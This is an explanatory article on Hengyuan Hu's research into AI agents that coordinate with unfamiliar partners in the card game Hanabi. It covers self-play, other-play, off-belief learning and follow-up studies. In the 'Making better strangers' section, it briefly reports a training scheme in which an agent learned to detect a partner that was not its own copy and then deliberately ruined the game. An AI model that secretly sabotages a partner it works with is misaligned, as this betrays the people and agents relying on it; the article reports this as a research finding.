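# Hengyuan Hu's research on AI agents that coordinate with unfamiliar partners

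## Who is Hengyuan Hu, and what problem does the research address?

Hengyuan Hu is an AI researcher who studies how artificial agents can cooperate with partners they have never met. He is first author of *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), written with Adam Lerer, Alex Peysakhovich and Jakob Foerster, and of *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). In each paper, Hu and his co-authors propose a way to train agents not to rely on private habits picked up from their training partners. They test both methods in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

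### Career

The earliest paper on the *Hengyuan Hu* page of dblp, a public computer science bibliography, is *Network Trimming* (2016), about reducing the computation neural networks need by removing some of their neurons. By 2019 Hu was at Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta, where his regular co-authors were Foerster, Lerer and Noam Brown, who had earlier built programs that beat professional poker players. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, October 2022) still listed his affiliation as Meta AI.

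He then moved to Stanford University. In August 2026 Stanford ILIAD's *People* page listed him as a PhD student in the group of Dorsa Sadigh, who designs algorithms for robots and other autonomous systems that must interact safely with people. It gave his interests as human-AI collaboration and robotic manipulation. His robotics work includes *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023), written with Suvir Mirchandani and Sadigh, which uses a policy copied from demonstrations to speed up trial-and-error learning. Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* page also lists *What's the Move?* (2025), on learning manipulation from demonstrations, and *HoMeR* (2026), on robots that move around while handling objects. He has also continued to work on games, co-authoring a November 2025 paper on superhuman play in Stratego, a competitive board game with hidden pieces. No public statement by Hu on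 AI safety or the risks of AI was found.

### Hanabi, and what a hint means

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, and most of the work described here uses the two-player version. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they can see their partner's hand but not their own. Together they try to build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card played correctly scores a point, for a maximum of 25.

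On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, names a colour or rank, and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token but removes the card for the rest of the game. Each colour has only one 5, so discarding a 5 makes a perfect score impossible. If a player plays a card that does not fit its pile, the team loses one of its three lives. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) used strict scoring, under which a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

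Suppose the game has just begun and Bob tells Alice that her second card is green. Under the rules, she now knows that this card is green and her other four are not, but she doesn't know its rank. If she sees no green cards in Bob's hand, her card could be any of the ten green ones, and only the three 1s can go on an empty pile. On that evidence alone, playing it would lose a life seven times out of ten. So far, Alice has only grounded information, which is what an action reveals under the rules without any guess about why the partner took it.

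Now suppose both players understand a colour hint that picks out a single card to mean "play this". Bob gives such a hint only when the card will fit, so Alice can play it at once and Bob does not need a second token to tell her the rank. This added meaning is a convention. Strong play depends heavily on such savings because tokens are scarce. But nothing in the rules makes this meaning better than others. Two other players could use the same hint to mean "keep this card", or even "discard your oldest card", and still play well as long as both understood it the same way.

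Researchers describe games like this as Dec-POMDPs (decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes): several agents share one reward, and each sees only part of the situation. An agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. The average score of a two-player team, $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, depends on both policies together. In self-play, the usual way to train such a team, one learning process controls both players and looks for the pair of policies that scores highest:

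$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$$

The search uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with the score as the reward. It can produce any convention that raises the team's score, however odd, because the formula has no term for whether an outsider could understand it.

This research belongs to cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work with one another and with people for joint benefit. The field also covers parties with different goals. Hanabi players share a single reward, so experiments with the game test coordination but not the bargaining and cheating that arise when interests conflict.

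### How far self-play got

Early hobbyists wrote human conventions into their Hanabi programs by hand, as Hu, Lerer, Brown and Foerster recount in *Learned Belief Search* (2021). Other hand-written programs used a code in which a single hint tells every other player something. These programs came close to perfect scores with three to five players, but the code works poorly with two. Nolan Bard and colleagues proposed the game as a test for learning agents in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) and released a standard simulator for it. Their best learning agent averaged 22.73 points with two players.

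Learning conventions by trial and error has a built-in difficulty. An agent that watches its partner act can work backwards, asking which hidden situations would have led the partner to do that. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a possible history of the game $\tau$, once the partner has taken action $u$, is

$$P(\tau \mid u) \propto \pi(u \mid \tau)\,B(\tau)$$

where $B$ is what the agent believed before and $\pi(u \mid \tau)$ is the chance that the partner's policy picks $u$ after seeing its own part of that history. Learning agents also have to explore, however, so some fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time they act at random. A random action could have come from any situation, which makes every action weaker evidence. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the partner's moves carry no information about its reasons, and the belief stays where it was.

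Hu and Foerster's answer was the Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD. During training, agents still explore by sometimes making random moves, but each agent's partner also receives the greedy action, the move the agent currently rates best, as an extra input. The partner can therefore learn what deliberate moves mean despite the exploration. After training, the agents stop exploring and always play the greedy action, so their partners no longer need the extra input.

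Hu and Foerster first tested the idea in a tiny game where one player's move can signal a private card to the other. A team can always earn 8 points without signalling and can earn 10 by signalling well. Ordinary Q-learning, in which an agent estimates how much each action will eventually earn, averaged about 9.5. With the greedy action as an added input, it averaged 9.97 over 100 runs.

In two-player Hanabi, their best model averaged 24.08 points and scored a perfect 25 in 56% of games. It combined SAD with an auxiliary task in which the agent also practises predicting hidden facts about its cards. The previous record for a learning agent was 23.92, set by the more complicated Bayesian Action Decoder. However, the greedy-action idea added rather little to the two-player score. The plain Q-learning agent that Hu and Foerster trained for comparison reached 23.97 at its best, well above the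 22.73 from the benchmark paper, so most of that improvement must have come from a better training set-up, which ran 6,400 games at once on a single machine. The idea helped more with five players, where SAD scored 23.01 and the strongest comparison agent scored 21.80.

That same month, Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) added search, the looking ahead that chess and Go programs do, in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*. Their method, SPARTA, starts from a "blueprint" policy that all the players have agreed on. Before a move, the searching player works out which hands it could be holding, based on everything that has happened and assuming its partner has followed the blueprint. For each of its roughly 20 possible moves, it then simulates many games to the end, with both players following the blueprint after that move, and averages the scores. If the best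 move beats the blueprint's choice by more than a small margin, the player makes it. In theory, this never lowers the expected score.

Searching is harder when both players do it, because each must work out what the other's search would have chosen. A player does not know exactly what its partner has seen, and in Hanabi there can be about 10 million possibilities to check. SPARTA therefore lets both players search only when few enough possibilities remain, and otherwise lets only one player search.

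Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, tested SPARTA over 2,000 games with a newer blueprint that averaged 24.23 points without search. Search by one player raised the average to 24.57. Search by both raised it to 24.61, with perfect scores in 75% of games, compared with 63% without search. They also tried a different search method that briefly retrains the policy network for the current position, so it can find moves that help only if both players depart from the blueprint. It averaged 24.62, essentially the same as SPARTA, but had a clearer lead in a harder version of Hanabi with two hint tokens (23.76 against 23.67).

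By March 2022, Hanabi scores had little room to improve. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) listed best results above 24.6 for every team size, and some shuffles of the deck make a perfect score impossible. Facebook AI (2019) had already announced the SPARTA bot as the first to exceed elite human performance at the game, based on the judgement of experienced players who evaluated it. That claim was about the bot's own play, and did not mean that a person would do well as its partner. Lerer also had uses beyond Hanabi in mind. Talking to Fortune (2019) about self-driving cars, he said that "you have to know how to communicate your actions".

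Hu and Foerster also published their code and trained agents, which stayed in use after the records were beaten. Hu and colleagues built other-play on the SAD code a few months after its release, and they used the interface released with SPARTA to let people play with their agents.

### Zero-shot coordination

All of these scores come from teams whose members share a policy. SPARTA's reasoning about hidden cards is sound only if the partner has followed the agreed blueprint, and a stranger has no such agreement. Hu and colleagues found that one of their SAD agents hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from a separate training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The two failed badly together, though each worked very well with its own training partner.

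The 2020 paper frames this as a question about the people who build agents. Suppose several designers will each build an agent, but they cannot tell one another how their agents will play. The agents will have to cooperate in games that nobody can name in advance. Which learning rule should the designers all agree to use? A learning rule here is a procedure that takes a description of a game and produces a policy for playing it. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars from different firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day.

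The designers can agree on a learning rule but not on a policy, partly because a policy belongs to a particular game and they do not know the games. They could still agree on a shortcut such as "whenever several actions are equally good, take the first on the list". Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that states and actions have no labels, so the agents have no common list to pick from. The agents must instead coordinate using the structure of the game. The problem of zero-shot coordination is to find a training method whose independently trained agents work together at first meeting, with no practice games and no record of how the other one plays.

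An older line of research, ad-hoc teamwork, also deals with unfamiliar teammates. A typical case is a robot that joins other robots to play football. The newcomer usually learns about its teammates while it plays with them, whereas an agent in the zero-shot problem arrives with a fixed policy and has no time to revise it. The larger difference is that partners in ad-hoc teamwork may have learned to play in any way, while a zero-shot agent needs to succeed only with partners whose designers were also preparing them to meet strangers. This makes the zero-shot problem easier to analyse, but it also excludes human partners from the strict definition, because nobody trained them by the agreed rule. Hu and his co-authors nevertheless give humans as their first example of a novel partner. They had to find out by experiment whether a solution for agents carries over to people.

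The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without talking. In his best-known puzzle, two friends have lost each other in New York City and each must guess where the other will go. People often succeed by choosing a focal point, a place that stands out to both because of their shared knowledge of the city. Hu and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case in which the parties lack this shared background. Two people playing Hanabi might both associate red with warning and read a red hint that way. An agent in the zero-shot problem has no grounds for doing so, because to its partner, an agent built by another designer, red is just one of five colours that could be swapped without changing the game.

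## How does other-play work, and does it solve the problem?

Hu and his co-authors introduce other-play with a one-move game that has no hidden cards. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they earn the points it is worth, and otherwise they earn nothing. When every lever is worth 1 point, the players can only guess, and they earn 0.1 points on average.

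Now suppose one lever is worth 0.9 points and the other nine are still worth 1.0. The levers have no labels, so nothing distinguishes the nine from one another. Two players who try for the full point have to guess which of the nine the other will pull, so they score 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is worth slightly less, but there is only one of it. If both players reason like this, they both pull it and score 0.9.

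Self-play never selects that lever. The two agents in a self-play team learn together, so they can settle on any one of the nine and earn 1.0. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play teams did this, then failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with other-play earned 0.9 with both their training partners and unfamiliar ones.

### The objective

A symmetry, written $\phi$, is a relabelling of a game's states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, any relabelling of the nine equal levers among themselves is a symmetry, but one that moves the 0.9 lever is not. Applying $\phi$ to a policy $\pi$ gives the same behaviour under new labels. If $\pi$ always pulls lever 3, and $\phi$ swaps levers 3 and 7, then $\phi(\pi)$ always pulls lever 7.

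Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-play instead looks for the pair that scores highest on average when a random symmetry relabels the second player's policy:

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\Phi|} \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries and $|\Phi|$ is their number, so each symmetry counts equally. The agent trains for a partner who follows the same strategy but may have made any of the arbitrary choices differently. A team that always pulls lever 3 earns 1.0 in self-play but only 1/9 by this measure, because $\phi$ sends the partner to each of the nine levers equally often. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so a team that pulls it still earns 0.9.

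Hu and colleagues also argue that other-play is the best rule for designers to agree on. Relabelling both players' policies in the same way leaves their score unchanged, so relabelling one player at random gives the same average score as relabelling each player independently. Independent relabelling represents the situation of two designers who share no labels. The researchers conclude that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other shared rule would give a higher score.

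Other-play requires only a small change to self-play. At the start of each training game, each agent receives its own random relabelling, through which it sees and acts in the game. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 permutations of the five colours. When Alice hints at what she sees as red cards, Bob may see the same cards as blue and receive a blue hint. He still learns which of his cards match, but the agents cannot build a code in which red means "play" and blue means "discard", because their colours will correspond differently in the next game.

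Conventions that treat all colours alike can survive other-play. One example is "a colour hint that picks out one card means play it". One other-play agent used a much odder convention, in which every colour hint meant "play your fifth card".

### Results in Hanabi

For the main test, Hu and colleagues trained 12 models with each of four methods, one for each combination of four network designs and three random seeds (starting numbers that make training runs differ). All four methods built on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), and two added its auxiliary task of predicting whether each card is playable, discardable or unknown.

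| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play raised SAD's cross-play score by almost 13 points and barely changed its self-play score. The auxiliary task alone did slightly better in cross-play, although it has nothing to do with symmetry, and combining the two did best. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions.

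Other-play gave almost perfect cross-play with the simplest models, but larger networks found a wider range of strategies and coordinated less well with one another. Removing colour codes was therefore not enough to make every training run learn the same way of playing.

### The test with people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, knowing nothing about how either worked. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot, and the order of the bots alternated.

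Teams with the other-play bot averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for teams with the self-play bot. They lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 85% for the self-play teams. The other-play bot's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three, and the same on two. A split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but the size of the advantage is uncertain because each bot played only 20 games, and the standard error on each average is about 1.2 points. The averages also include points from games in which teams lost all their lives, which strict scoring would count as zero.

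The self-play bot averaged 20.99 points with other bots that differed from it only in their random seed, but people who played with it scored less than half of that.

A later test was less encouraging. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with the other-play bot and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Scores did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot and said they trusted and understood it more. One person strongly preferred SmartBot despite scoring 35 points over three games with it and 70 with the other-play bot. Experienced players were the most critical of the other-play bot. Siu and colleagues point out that people who play Hanabi usually agree on conventions beforehand and discuss the game afterwards, rather than preparing to play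 with strangers.

### When there is more than one best policy

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) identified a gap in the argument that other-play is optimal. Foerster co-wrote both this paper and the other-play paper. The original argument relies on a single policy scoring highest under the other-play objective. If several do, two designers can both follow the rule correctly and still end up with agents that fail when paired.

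Treutlein and colleagues make the problem precise by defining a "label-free coordination game". Each designer receives a copy of the same game with randomly shuffled labels, trains a team on it and keeps one member. These members, each from a different designer, then play together. The goal is to find one learning algorithm to recommend to all the designers.

Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they do not. After the first round, each sees what the other pulled. They can only guess in the first round, so they average zero. If they happen to match, they can both repeat that lever or both switch to the other one, and either plan is certain to win the second round. If they do not match, they guess again. Each plan therefore earns 1/2 point on average, and no policy does better under Treutlein and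 colleagues' version of other-play, which also treats the two players as interchangeable.

But a player who repeats does badly with a player who switches. Whenever they match in round one, they are certain to miss in round two, so they average −1/2. Treutlein and colleagues found in their experiments that other-play learned both plans about equally often. They suggest that the same problem may explain some of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores that remained in Hanabi when Hu and colleagues added other-play to plain SAD.

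To fix this, Treutlein and colleagues proposed training several policies and choosing among them with a tie-breaking function that all the designers share. They used a neural network with fixed random weights, which assigns a number to each possible course of play. Each designer keeps the policy with the highest average number. Treutlein and colleagues proved that this method is optimal in the label-free problem, and in their experiments it brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical maximum.

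Treutlein and colleagues still find this fix unsatisfactory because a random network is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. A natural preference for simplicity might justify "repeat what worked", but in some games no such justification exists. In another of their lever games, the two players have slightly different roles, and the best other-play policies designate one of them to switch levers after a mismatch, though neither is the obvious choice. The researchers think a sensible agent would guess again here, but other-play never learns to because guessing scores lower under its objective.

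Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the problem needed restating. In their version, designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not on details such as random seeds, parameters or code, which rules out a shared random network. Each designer then writes the algorithm independently and trains an agent on a randomly chosen game. The researchers concede that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, which makes the new version hard to express mathematically.

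### Doing without a list of symmetries

Other-play also needs someone to supply the game's symmetries. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi but can be very hard in a large game with less obvious structure. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, proposed learning the symmetries instead. They also loosened the definition, so that a relabelling counts as a symmetry if it turns good self-play policies into other good self-play policies, even if it doesn't leave the rules of the game unchanged.

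Each agent first trains several self-play policies. It then picks a pair of actions to swap and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the altered policies still score well. It repeats this for other pairs, keeps the relabellings that work best and uses them for other-play. Because these relabellings can connect strategies that differ in more than colour, the agent has to coordinate with a wider range of partners.

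In Hanabi, agents with 11 learned relabellings averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents with all 120 colour permutations and 4.02 for plain self-play agents. These runs used a different base algorithm from the 2020 tests, so the 8.61 can't be compared with the earlier figures. In Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare orders, the learned relabellings raised cross-play from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered self-play from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores therefore shrank mainly because the agents did much worse in self-play. Muglich and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails in the two-lever game, where no relabelling turns "repeat" into "switch".

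A simpler approach needs no symmetries. Many reinforcement learning methods include an entropy bonus, a small reward for choosing randomly that keeps the agent exploring. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of an unusually large bonus in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. A private code helps only if the partner follows it fairly reliably. If both players act randomly enough, neither gains much by favoring one arbitrary code, so no code develops. After training, the agent stops choosing randomly and always takes the action it rated most likely.

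In two-player Hanabi, a standard algorithm with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. Raising the coefficient to 0.05 left self-play almost unchanged at 24.48 but increased cross-play to 24.45, slightly above the previous record of 24.30. Changing one ordinary setting therefore nearly closed the gap that other-play was invented to address, at least in this game.

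Forkel and colleagues also proved that, when the bonus is large enough, training always leads to the same policy, and that no symmetry of the game changes this policy. The proof covers an idealised learner that stores a separate entry for every situation and follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to ordinary noisy steps, but they withdrew that part after finding a mistake in it. The proof therefore doesn't cover the Hanabi result, which is an experimental finding about neural networks.

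The method can also keep agents from learning good strategies that require a reliable partner, because an agent that trains with a very random partner learns not to rely on it. In the cooperative card game Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could barely learn to play.

### Do separate training runs count as strangers?

Most of these scores come from agents that one team trained with the same code, changing little more than the random seed. Under the revised problem statement, independent designers would write their own code, and small differences between programs might matter. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training other-play agents for Yokai with 22 variants of the same program, which differed in details such as network type, starting weights and learning-rate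 schedule.

Wolski and colleagues discarded half of the variants because they played too poorly even with their own training partners. Among the other 11, agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different variants averaged 4.85. The difference is well within the margin of error, so pairing random seeds was a fair substitute for pairing programs in this case. But the researchers tested only one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method, and a single team made all the variants. Programmers working from a written description might differ in ways this team did not think to try.

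Partners trained by another method are a harder test for other-play. In the lever game, an other-play agent pulls the 0.9 lever, which a self-play partner never pulls, so they earn nothing. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) reports that leading zero-shot methods do poorly in Hanabi with agents trained in other ways. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023), Cui, Lupu and colleagues' other-play bot averaged 24.14 points with itself but did much worse with three other competent bots, averaging 4.77 with one that favoured colour hints, 9.25 with one that imitated human games and 12.21 with one trained by off-belief learning.

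### Making better strangers

Hu co-authored that study, which aimed to produce competent test partners with different conventions. Hu also worked on an earlier attempt, Trajectory Diversity (2021), which added a term to the training objective that rewards a group of agents for playing differently from one another. Cui and colleagues object that agents can satisfy such a term with trivial differences, much as a walking robot could wiggle a finger instead of learning a new gait.

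Cui and colleagues tried rewarding an agent for scoring well with itself and badly with a chosen bot, called the repulser, whose style it was meant to differ from. The agent learned to recognise when its partner was not a copy of itself, then deliberately ruined the game. One such agent, trained against the other-play bot, knowingly played more than two unplayable cards per game with it. It also scored about one point or less with every other established bot. Such agents are poor partners for testing how well others coordinate.

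Adversarial Diversity prevents the agent from telling its partners apart. At each move in training, the program randomly picks an imagined partner for the next step. At first, it picks the repulser a quarter of the time and the agent itself otherwise. When it picks the repulser, it reinterprets all the earlier moves as if the repulser had made them and reverses the sign of the reward. The agent chooses its move without knowing which partner it will get, so openly bad moves no longer help, and it has to find moves that are useful under its own conventions but misleading under the repulser's.

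The agent trained this way against the other-play bot averaged 24.33 with itself and about 2 with the other-play bot. But it scored around 20 with both the colour-hint bot and the off-belief bot, and it almost never played a card that was unplayable given the information it had. It scored low with the other-play bot because it followed different conventions, such as using colour hints to point out playable cards.

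The method was less consistent for other repulsers. Independent runs against the off-belief bot produced agents that scored an average of only 8.33 when paired with one another, so they had not converged on a single alternative style. The main obstacle to building a large and varied set of partners is the amount of computation needed, since each new agent requires a sequence of seven policies, each with its own model of the hidden cards.

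## How does off-belief learning avoid arbitrary conventions?

Other-play stops agents from building codes out of interchangeable colours, but some arbitrary conventions don't involve anything interchangeable. In Hanabi, a player can point out a playable red 3 by naming its colour or its rank. Either habit works if both players share it, but other-play cannot average over the two because no relabelling of the game turns colours into ranks. Most other-play agents end up hinting ranks. In the original study, one of the 12 training runs produced an agent that hinted colours instead, and it was the worst partner for the others.

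Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, approached the problem differently. They restricted what an agent may conclude from its partner's moves.

### The rule

Off-belief learning starts from a fixed policy, $\pi_0$, and produces a new one, $\pi_1$. At each turn, an agent interprets all earlier moves as if players following $\pi_0$ had made them, then looks for the best move assuming everyone will follow $\pi_1$ from now on. The first assumption is false, since the partner has been following $\pi_1$ all along, but it keeps the agents from reading private meanings into each other's moves.

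Suppose $\pi_0$ picks moves at random. When Bob tells Alice that her second card is green, she interprets the hint as if a random player had given it. She still learns the card's colour, but she infers nothing from Bob's choice of this hint over another. Bob knows that Alice will interpret the hint this way and make good use of the colour later, so he has a reason to tell her useful facts but gains nothing by using a code.

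The value of a position to player $i$ is

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$$

Here $\tau^i$ is what player $i$ has seen and done, and $\tau$ is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. $P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)$ is the probability of that history given $\tau^i$ if everyone had followed $\pi_0$, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the average score still to come if everyone now follows $\pi_1$. The agent makes the same calculation for each possible action, and $\pi_1$ favours the actions with the highest values. Lowering the temperature, $T$, strengthens this preference, and as $T$ approaches zero, the agent always takes the action with the highest value.

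A random player's choices do not depend on the hidden cards, so their probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule, and a random $\pi_0$ leaves only grounded information. Hu and colleagues prove that any $\pi_0$ that ignores private information has the same effect, and that as $T$ approaches zero, $\pi_1$ becomes an optimal policy among those that rely only on grounded information.

Hu and his coauthors also prove that each choice of $\pi_0$ and $T$ leads to only one $\pi_1$. At the last move of a game, the agent's beliefs depend only on $\pi_0$ and there are no later moves to predict, so each action has one value. The move before it depends only on $\pi_0$ and that last move, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move. Two designers who start from the same $\pi_0$ and $T$ should therefore arrive at compatible agents. This reasoning doesn't work for self-play, because what the last player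 should believe depends on how the earlier players choose, and their choices depend on how the last player will respond.

The proof requires players to take turns. If two players choose between two levers at the same time and score only if they match, there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, and off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous moves in an artificial order and hiding the first move from the second player, although the order can change the resulting policy.

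This fix does not always lead to good play. In the ten-lever game from the other-play paper, the second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random, and would then prefer the nine levers worth 1.0 to the one worth 0.9. The first player, expecting this, would also choose among the nine. They would average about 0.11 points, while other-play earns 0.9.

### The cat-and-dog game

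Hu and colleagues first tested off-belief learning in a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a barrier, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also remove the barrier, which loses 5 points, or end the game, which earns 1. Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5.

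If Alice and Bob have agreed on a code, such as "light on means cat", they score 10 points every time they use the light. If they are strangers, the two possible codes are equally likely, so they score 10 half the time and lose 10 the other half, for an average of 0. If Alice removes the barrier instead, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, so the team always scores 5.

Self-play agents learned to use the light in all ten training runs, but which of the two codes they learned varied between runs. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from different runs, about half the pairs earned 10 points and the rest lost 10.

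The researchers also tried cognitive hierarchies, a model from behavioural game theory that likewise starts from a random policy. Each new level learns the best response to the levels below it. At level 1, Alice expects Bob to act randomly, so he might guess wrongly even when he can see the animal, and she ends the game for 1 point. At higher levels, the agents switched directly to arbitrary light codes and never settled on removing the barrier.

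Off-belief learning also begins with a random policy, but uses it only to interpret past actions. If Bob sees the light, he assumes that it means nothing and takes his 0.5. Alice can predict this, and can also predict that Bob will guess correctly if he sees the animal. Her options are therefore worth 0.5, 1 and 5 points, so she chooses the best one and removes the barrier. The agents learned this in all ten runs, and earned 5 points whether paired with themselves or with agents from other runs.

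### Training on imagined hands

Hanabi has far too many histories to apply the formula directly, so Hu and colleagues let $\pi_1$ play real games, and they correct its beliefs with a belief model. They don't have $\pi_0$ play up to some point before $\pi_1$ takes over, because a random player almost never reaches the positions that a good player needs to practise.

The belief model comes from *Learned Belief Search*, a faster method related to SPARTA. SPARTA searches using an exact list of the hands a player could hold. *Learned Belief Search* replaces the list with a neural network that predicts the hand one card at a time, from oldest to newest, taking its earlier predictions into account. In two-player Hanabi, this kept 55% of the benefit of exact search with 35.8 times less computation, or 91% with 4.6 times less. It also made search practical with hands of six or seven cards.

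Off-belief learning uses the same kind of network for training:

1. Players following $\pi_0$ play many games, and the belief model learns to predict a player's hand from what that player has seen.
2. The learning agent plays a game. On its turn, it chooses an action as usual.
3. The belief model samples a hand that the agent could be holding if everyone had followed $\pi_0$. This creates an imagined version of the game, which looks the same to the agent as the real one.
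4. The program makes the agent's move in the imagined game, and its partner replies using the current $\pi_1$.
5. The agent adds up the points from those two moves and its own estimate of what the rest of the imagined game is worth. It uses this total to update its value for the action, and the real game continues.

The agent thus never learns from what its partner's real moves implied about its real hand. Hu and colleagues point out that giving ordinary self-play agents the grounded probabilities as an extra input would not work, because the agents could ignore the input and still develop conventions.

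### Adding conventions one level at a time

A purely grounded player misses a great deal in Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues restore some inference by repeating the procedure with $\pi_1$ as the new starting policy. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner's past moves came from a level 1 agent, which shares useful facts and takes good opportunities. If the partner passes up a move that looked helpful, the level 2 agent can infer that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. In theory, each level scores at least as well as the one before, apart from a small loss due to the temperature.

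Some conventions develop from the order in which the level 1 policy gives hints. It names a card's colour or its rank first, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a card that can be played. The level 2 belief model learns this pattern, so the choice of hint starts to carry information about the card, and later levels strengthen the convention. Every training run can arrive at these conventions because they start from a practical reason for giving one hint before the other.

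Hu and colleagues trained each method five times and tested the agents with three kinds of unfamiliar partner. One favours rank hints, another favours colour hints, and the third is a human proxy trained by behavioural cloning on about 240,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank bot | With colour bot | With human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
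| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scored almost 21 out of 25 points in Hanabi without any conventions. It had full information about the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. In most other cases it had only the rank, but the card was often safe to play whatever its colour, as any 1 is at the start of the game.

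By level 4, the agents matched other-play in self-play and beat it by two points in cross-play. Their score with the human proxy was almost twice other-play's, although still below the 21.01 that the proxy scored with a copy of itself. Other-play's high score with the rank bot means little, because the rank bot is one of the five other-play agents. Extra levels did not always help, since scores with the rank bot peaked at level 2, as did scores with the human proxy in three-player Hanabi, at 14.09.

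### K-level reasoning as a rival

In k-level reasoning, a close relative of cognitive hierarchies, each level learns the best response to the level directly below. Earlier attempts to use it in Hanabi trained one level at a time and averaged only 17.17 in cross-play. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) raised the average to 22.14 in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* by training all five levels at once. They then added a final agent that learns to play well with the whole hierarchy, and it averaged 23.29.

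Cui and colleagues think the improvement arises because each agent's partner keeps changing during training. An agent whose partner never changes can learn to exploit that partner's quirks. When the researchers paired level 5 agents with level 4 agents from other runs, the teams lost all their lives in about 20% of games under the old scheme and 0.6% under the new one.

The final K-level reasoning agent scored 16.59 with a human proxy. The score for level 4 off-belief agents is 16.00 in the 2022 paper and 16.76 in the 2021 paper, so neither method has a clear lead with this kind of partner. However, K-level reasoning is simpler to run because it does not need a simulator that can switch to an imagined hand mid-game.

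### Where off-belief learning falls short

Uniqueness holds for exact calculations, but neural networks only approximate them. In Hanabi, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores grew from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. In the cat-and-dog game, higher levels differed visibly between runs. Hu and colleagues explain that some situations rarely come up in training, so small errors about them grow from one level to the next. As a remedy, they suggest a higher temperature or more regularisation (adjustments that discourage overfitting). All these agents also came from one team's code. Wolski and colleagues found that other-play agents coordinate well across different versions of a program, but they leave open whether off-belief learning agents do too.

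In cross-play, the large entropy bonus that Forkel and colleagues tested has since overtaken off-belief learning, with 24.45 points against 23.76 for level 4.

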